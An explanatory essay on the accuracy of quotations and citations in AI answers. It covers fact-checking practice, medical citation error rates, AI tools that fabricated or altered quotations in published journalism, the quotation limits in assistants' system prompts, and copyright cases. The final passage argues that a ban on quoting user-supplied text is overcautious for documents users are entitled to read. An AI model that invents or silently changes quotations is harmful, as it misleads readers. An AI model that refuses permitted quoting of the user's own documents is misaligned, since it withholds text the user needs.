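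Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, disagreed with this part of the ruling. White argued that a reporter who quotes words the speaker is known not to have used is knowingly publishing a falsehood. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". Reporters who aren't sure of the exact words can leave out the quotation marks.

White's solution suits AI better than the majority's. The majority tolerated small changes mainly because turning speech into print is difficult, and an AI that copies from a text doesn't have this difficulty.

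The Court allowed the case to continue on five of the six passages, but its ruling didn't establish that Malcolm had done anything wrong, because at that stage it had to assume that Masson's account was true wherever the tapes didn't contradict it. AJR, a magazine about journalism, reports that a jury later found in Malcolm's favour. It decided that two of the five quotations were false, but that she hadn't recklessly falsified one of them and that the other wasn't defamatory.

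### Checking quotations against tapes and notes

A magazine fact-checker typically collects the writer's notes, recordings and documents, compares the article with them line by line, and phones people to confirm the facts. A checker from *The New Yorker* phoned Masson before publication. He claimed he had complained about errors and asked to see his quotations, but the checker disputed his account of the call. A phone call is a weak check on exact wording because speakers may not remember what they said or may regret it. Reuters lets journalists verify a quotation with the speaker but forbids them to let the speaker retract or materially change it.

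Comparing the quotations with the tapes would have been a better check. Malcolm had told the magazine's editor in chief that all the quotations came from the tapes, so a checker could have asked where each one was. She later offered to play the tapes to any editors of *The New York Times Book Review* who had "40 or 50 short hours to spare". Hardly anyone would accept, but with a tape number and time beside each quotation, the same check would take minutes. Malcolm also said that some conversations had gone unrecorded and that she had typed up her notes of them and thrown away the originals, so nobody could check those quotations against an original record.

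The checker also has to compare the whole quotation. The passage about the "greatest analyst" ends with "Analysis stands or falls with me now", which Masson did say on tape. A checker who looked up only that sentence would have wrongly approved the rest.

The accuracy of published quotations is hard to judge because outsiders can rarely compare them with what the speaker said. Editors at the *Los Angeles Times* and other papers acknowledged in 1989 that altered quotations can be hard to detect. *Journalistic quotation accuracy* describes a case where a recording was available. The columnist Maureen Dowd had quoted Chirlane McCray criticizing another woman in politics, but Dowd had paraphrased parts of McCray's answer and joined them in reverse order. One case can't show how common such changes are.

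### False quotations that editors missed

AI tools have created new ways for false quotations to get into print. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that 26 quotations in his own book about AI and truth didn't hold up. The book has more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing, with over 4,000 tracked changes. He discovered the problem after a *New York Times* reporter asked him, five days after the book came out, for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency.

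He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and he believes it "fixed" some of the quotations. He and his editors caught obvious faults such as dead links but missed some false quotations that read smoothly. Comparing every quotation with its source after the last round of editing would have caught them. An earlier comparison might have missed some, because an AI can alter a quotation that an editor has already approved.

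One of the false quotations was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, and a message to her would have exposed it. For the new edition, Rosenbaum confirmed her words with her by text. The publisher couldn't have contacted an anonymous researcher this way, so it needed to see the notes or document the quotation came from.

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a list of similar cases for the trade publication Press Gazette. One is a *New York Times* article, published on 14 April 2026, that quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, using words he hadn't said. According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the article had him calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. In its correction on 1 May, reproduced in CJR's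 *Erroneous AI* (2026), the newspaper said that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". Searching a transcript of the speech for "turncoats" would have shown that the quotation was false.

CJR also describes an error at *The Sacramento Bee* that the same search wouldn't have caught. An AI tool rewrote the paper's reporting on sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence confused the experiences of different women. The original reporters reviewed the new version and missed the error. To catch it, they would have had to trace each allegation back to the woman who made it.

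### Page numbers and the habits of different fields

In scholarship, page numbers help readers find a passage in the source, as times do for a tape. American Psychological Association style, common in the social sciences, requires a page number for a quotation but makes one optional for a paraphrase. Modern Language Association style, common in literary studies, calls for page numbers for both if the source has them.

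One reason to be less strict about page numbers for paraphrases than for quotations is that a paraphrase may condense the argument of a whole article, while a quotation always comes from a particular place. But many paraphrases restate a single sentence or number, and the writer could easily give the page for those. Checkers can find a quotation by searching an electronic copy, so they now need page numbers more for these paraphrases.

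Humanities scholars quote far more than scientists do, largely because the wording is often their evidence. A biographer showing how Masson saw himself would need his exact words, since "intellectual gigolo" and "much too junior" give very different impressions. A chemist can report a melting point in any words without changing the result. Humanities scholars also cite more books, and without a page number, a passage is harder to find in a book than in a short scientific article with standard sections. But wording can matter in science too, since a paraphrase can easily lose a hedge.

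### One medical citation in six

Scientists therefore rely heavily on paraphrase with a citation, and medical researchers have studied its accuracy for 40 years. They use "quotation error" to mean that the cited source doesn't support the statement, not that the words inside quotation marks are wrong.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked 32,074 citations against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of citations contained an error. In about half of these, or 8.0% of all citations, the article seriously misrepresented its source or the source didn't support the claim. For example, one article made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that didn't mention the disorder. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described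 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The total also includes citations of a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper. These made up 5.3% of citations in the 18 studies that counted them. They make checking harder, but the claim may still be correct, so the 8.0% is a better baseline for serious failures.

The error rate doesn't seem to have improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total at 25.4%, and the 2025 figure of 16.9% is lower because the method changed. Many studies report how many references they checked but not how often the articles cited each one. For those studies, the researchers in 2025 assumed an average of 1.56 citations per reference, which lowers the error rate. The same adjustment reduces the 2015 estimate to 17.0%. The 24 studies that didn't need it averaged 21.5%, so 16.9% may be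 too low. Results vary so much that another study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

These human error rates can be roughly compared with those of AI systems. In Worledge and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the share of citations that supported nothing in their sentence ranged from 2.3% for entailed answers to 17.6% for the system that looked for sources after answering, so some systems did better than the medical literature, at 8.0%, and others did worse. The comparison is rough because crowd workers judged the AI's citations from short passages, while the medical studies compared articles with their full sources. Even an AI that matched the human rate could be too unreliable for a doctor to trust without checking.

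Readers may give citations more credit than they deserve. In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) quotes a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine* who warned that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". Baethge and Jergas found that a journal's prestige is a poor predictor of how accurate its citations are.

They recommend that authors read the papers they cite rather than rely on abstracts, and put each reference directly beside its claim. They also recommend that editors and reviewers spot-check citations. If 8% of an article's citations are seriously wrong and the errors are randomly distributed, an editor who checks ten has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of finding at least one of the errors. Checking 20 raises the chance to about 81%.

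### Patchwriting

Some paraphrases stay too close to the source. Writing teachers use the term "patchwriting" for text that keeps most of the source's words and structure but swaps in a few synonyms or rearranges a phrase. A patchwritten version of the invented line about naps might be:

> A nap before the shift can reduce medication errors by 15% among night nurses in hospitals in Norway.

Fifteen of these 18 words are in fragments copied from the report without quotation marks. The changes are harmless except for "can", which is slightly stronger than the report's "may", and a checker could easily overlook it among so many familiar words.

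A program would immediately report the changed word in a marked quotation. With an honest paraphrase, the checker knows the wording is new and looks for differences in meaning. A patchwritten sentence doesn't show which words are the writer's. Software that looks for long copied passages can also miss it, since the copied runs may be short. The longest in this example is only eight words.

*Telling the Truth*, a guide from ACES, a society of editors, objects to plagiarism partly because it "hides the sources of information from the audience". Suppose two AI answers copy the same sentence from the hospital report without quotation marks or a citation. A reader could take them for two independent confirmations, when both rest on one trial. A citation would reveal the shared source, but without quotation marks the reader still couldn't tell whether the wording was the report's or the AI's.

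### Which rules an AI can follow

The Canadian Press rule about unrecorded speech is probably the most useful one for AI. Reporters who haven't recorded someone's words should paraphrase them rather than reconstruct them from memory. Similarly, an AI should use quotation marks only for text it has in front of it, not for words it remembers from training. AP's order of preference is also easy to apply to AI. A writer should quote exactly, paraphrase if the quotation doesn't work, and leave the statement out if its meaning is unclear.

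The medical recommendations apply to AI answers with one adjustment. An AI that has read only an abstract or a review should try to fetch the original paper. If it can't, it should cite what it actually read, because citing the original would mislead the reader about where the claim came from.

Permission to correct grammar in quotations is less suitable for AI answers. A reporter who heard the interview can judge what the speaker meant and explain the correction to an editor. Ward recommends that journalists be ready to give a good reason for any change. An AI copying from a text rarely has a good reason to change it, and even harmless corrections make the quotation harder to verify.

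Other practices work because a person has something to lose. AP can dismiss journalists who break its rules, and the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed a reporter for fabricating quotations. Baethge and Jergas suggest asking authors for a written statement that their citations are accurate. An AI could add such a statement to every answer, but the statement would be worth little unless a person or company faced consequences when it was false. In its correction, the *New York Times* faulted the reporter for not checking the AI's output, and Rosenbaum accepted responsibility for the errors in his book.

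Readers can't check an anonymous quotation themselves, so they have to trust the news organisation that published it. AP allows its journalists to use information from an anonymous source only if a manager knows who the source is. An AI that repeats an anonymous quotation should name the organisation that published it. If it can't find one, it should leave the quotation out.

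## Copyright limits on how much an AI may quote

Some developers limit how much their assistants may copy, which can prevent an AI from quoting a whole sentence. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts it conveys, so restating a fact is legally safer than copying the sentence that contains it. The copy would be easier to check, however.

Publishers also lose money when an answer replaces a visit to their site. In *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Kitson, 2026), the news site TechCentral reports that online media have lost traffic as chatbots' news summaries increasingly replace search results. Both a long quotation and a good paraphrase can have this effect.

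### The limits in system prompts

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user's first message. In May 2026, commenters on *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* shared extracts from several system prompts. The table adds two that Anthropic has published since.

| Assistant | Date | Limit | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai (Opus 4.7) | May 2026 | Under 15 words per quotation, one quotation per source | Users' extracts |
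| Page-fetching tool in Claude Code | Spring 2026 | 125 characters per quotation | Leaked source code |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) | May 2026 | 25 quoted words per source, except Reddit | Users' extracts |
| Claude apps (Fable 5.1) | September 2026 | No passages from books or articles | Anthropic |
| Claude apps (Opus 5) | November 2026 | None in the core prompt | Anthropic |

ChatGPT's prompt also restricted paraphrase by limiting how many words of an answer could draw on any one source, usually to 200. Claude described a similar rule to a user, saying that it avoids summaries that could substitute for reading the original.

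Users' extracts are weaker evidence than published prompts because a model can misreport its instructions, but other extracts agree with these. Search Engine Land reported a separate investigation of ChatGPT's search tool, which also found that Reddit was the only site exempt from the word limits. PPC Land's *Claude AI system prompt leak reveals search mechanisms* describes an earlier leak with the same limit of under 15 words for Claude. The stated reasons were legal compliance and avoiding harm to copyright holders.

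It is unclear which limits still apply. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) bars Claude from reproducing passages from books and articles "in whole or in part". Read literally, this would rule out even a five-word quotation. But the rule is in a section about refusing requests and deals mostly with song lyrics, so it is probably aimed at requests for copies, not quotations used as evidence. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison notes that Anthropic added the rule within days of news that two music publishers were suing it.

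Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains neither that ban nor a word limit. But according to Fable 5.1's answers to Willison, its instructions for web search and citation were in separate blocks outside the published prompt. The 15-word limit may therefore still apply when Claude searches the web. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the ChatGPT limits.

These limits apply to particular products, not to the models themselves. A business that builds a product on a model writes its own instructions. For example, V7 Labs announced in *GPT-6 Astra, Quoted Sources, and Complete Run Transcripts* (2026) that its product now shows the exact quoted text behind an answer.

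### Forty words cut to fourteen

Suppose a hospital guideline (again invented) contains this 40-word sentence:

> Hospitals should offer all nurses on night duty a 20-minute nap during the shift if at least two other nurses remain on the ward, except in intensive care, where a senior nurse must first confirm that every patient is stable.

The first 14 words are the recommendation, the next ten are a condition, and the last 16 are an exception. An AI paraphrases the sentence like this:

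> Hospitals should offer night nurses a 20-minute nap if at least two colleagues stay on the ward. In intensive care, a doctor must first confirm that every patient is stable.

The paraphrase has two mistakes. "Colleagues" could include a porter, and the guideline requires a senior nurse, not a doctor. Whether a reader can notice them depends on which words the AI quotes beside its answer.

| Quotation | What the reader can check | Mistakes the reader can catch |
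|---|---|---|
| First 14 words: "Hospitals should offer … during the shift" | The recommendation | Neither |
| A different 14 words: "if at least two other nurses remain on the ward, except in intensive care" | The condition, and that intensive care is an exception | "Colleagues" |
| First 24 words, within ChatGPT's limit | The recommendation and the condition | "Colleagues" |
| All 40 words | Everything | Both |

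The first quotation is the most misleading because it makes the recommendation look unconditional and gives the reader no sign that anything is missing. It is also the most natural choice, since it reads as a complete sentence. If an AI can quote only 14 words, it should usually quote the condition, which a paraphrase can easily distort.

An AI limited to one quotation per source can't quote both a finding from a report's summary and the limitation from page 30, even if both are short. A tight word limit also makes it harder to fully support a claim, which took longer quotations in the clinical study.

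### Quotation rights without a word count

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, allows people to quote from a work that is already lawfully public. Under Article 10(1), the quotation must be "compatible with fair practice" and no longer than its purpose justifies. Member countries must provide this exception for works the treaty protects (Ricketson, 2003, *WIPO Study on Limitations and Exceptions of Copyright and Related Rights*). In *Article 10(1) Berne*, Aplin and Bently (2020) call fair practice the most important of the article's conditions and write that the concept made it possible for countries to agree on an exception.

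The European Union's quotation exception, Article 5(3)(d) of its 2001 copyright directive, covers quotation "for purposes such as criticism or review" and requires the writer to name the source and author where possible. In *Pelham* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice described a quotation as an extract used to illustrate an assertion, defend an opinion or compare the work with the claims of the person quoting it. An AI that quotes a guideline to support its answer seems to be illustrating an assertion, but it would still have to meet the exception's other conditions.

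US courts decide whether copying is "fair use" by weighing four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- the amount copied and how important that part is to the whole work
- the effect on the work's market or value

None of these laws sets a word limit, and even a short extract can infringe. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that copying just 11 words can count as reproducing part of a work if those words express the author's own creativity. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court rejected a fair-use defence for a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of some 200,000 words.

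Longer quotations can also be lawful. Forty words are 0.08% of a 50,000-word guideline but 10% of a 400-word news story, and a guideline's publisher is unlikely to lose a reader over one sentence. A fixed word limit is the same for both. Companies probably accept this because a model can count words more easily than it can weigh the four fair-use factors in every answer.

### Rulings on copied and summarised articles

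Reproducing whole texts carries the most copyright risk. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of German songs.

Summaries are harder to judge, but two federal rulings in New York suggest where the limit may be. In April 2025, one judge dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over ChatGPT's bullet-point abridgements of its articles, which differed from the originals in style and structure. That November, in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, another judge allowed publishers to pursue a claim that Cohere's AI summaries followed their articles' expression too closely. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue.

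The most relevant European case is *Like Company v Google*, a dispute over chatbot answers partly identical to text on a publisher's website (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling*, 2025). Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, relies on an EU directive that gives press publishers the right to control online uses of their work. Companies such as Google may still use "individual words or very short extracts" without permission (Verfassungsblog, 2025), but the directive doesn't define how short these must be.

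On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, concluded that a chatbot can infringe this right when it retrieves and reuses press articles in real time. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes both: giving an answer that lets readers skip the article, and taking text from behind a paywall. A chatbot may still use the facts that an article reports.

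This makes paraphrase safer than copying but not completely safe. It also conflicts with some earlier arguments in Google's favour. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argued that paraphrased summaries within "very short extracts" fall outside the publishers' right. Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the court, which was still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

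The largest US case about news articles was also still undecided in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes an October brief in which the *New York Times* and other publishers argue that retrieving their articles to answer questions isn't fair use.

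Two other American decisions from autumn 2026 have limited relevance here. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw content, but stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case. AppleInsider's *Judge gives Google legal permission to steal content for AI summaries* (2026) covers a case that publishers lost over Google's summaries. Despite the headline, it was an antitrust case, so it didn't settle whether the summaries infringe copyright.

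### Links that open at the passage

An AI that can't display a long passage can still link to it. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* recommends text-fragment links, which add some of the passage's words to the end of a web page's address. The browser then scrolls to those words and highlights them. For a long passage, the link needs only the first and last few words, so an AI could link to all 40 words of the guideline sentence while quoting 14 or none.

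The link fails if the page has changed or the reader can't get past a paywall. Few readers opened sources in the experiments described earlier, and someone who reads only the 14-word quotation still won't learn about intensive care.

Publishers object to the AI's answer, but they have little reason to object to the link below it, since the link brings them visitors and the EU press right doesn't cover hyperlinks. William Fry's *CJEU to Rule on AI Chatbots and Copyright in Landmark Case* sets out Like Company's argument that chatbot answers replace visits to its sites and reduce its advertising income. A highlighted link doesn't prevent this when readers are satisfied with the answer.

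### Licensed and public-domain text

A company can also pay for the right to quote. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks publishers' licensing deals and their lawsuits, which by November included new ones against Brave and Anthropic. In their October brief, the *New York Times* and the other publishers argue that putting articles online did not give OpenAI and Microsoft an implied licence.

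Licensing can skew which sources an AI quotes. OpenAI has had a content deal with Reddit since 2024, which probably explains why Reddit is exempt from ChatGPT's 25-word limit on quotations. The exemption lets ChatGPT quote an anonymous commenter's views on naps in full, but not a guideline sentence longer than 25 words.

An AI can quote public-domain text without a licence. In the United States, this includes statutes, court opinions and reports written by federal employees, so an AI that answers legal questions can often quote as much as the reader needs. But commercial publishers' summaries of those opinions and medical societies' guidelines may be protected. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 makes an exception for songs and poems first published before 1929, but it doesn't mention old books or articles.

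### Documents the user supplies

When a user uploads a document and asks about it, a long quotation can't replace a visit to the publisher, because the user already has the text. The lawsuits described above mostly concern articles that AI companies collected themselves, and publishers don't seem to have objected specifically to quoting a document back to the person who supplied it. They might object if users routinely pasted in paywalled articles and shared the results.

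An assistant may be barred from quoting a text even when the user supplies it. Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude must not reproduce song lyrics even if the user pastes them in line by line and claims to have written them. This precaution makes some sense for lyrics, because Claude can't confirm who wrote them, but much less for a hospital's own guideline or a company's own contract, where the user may need the exact wording of a condition and is entitled to read it.
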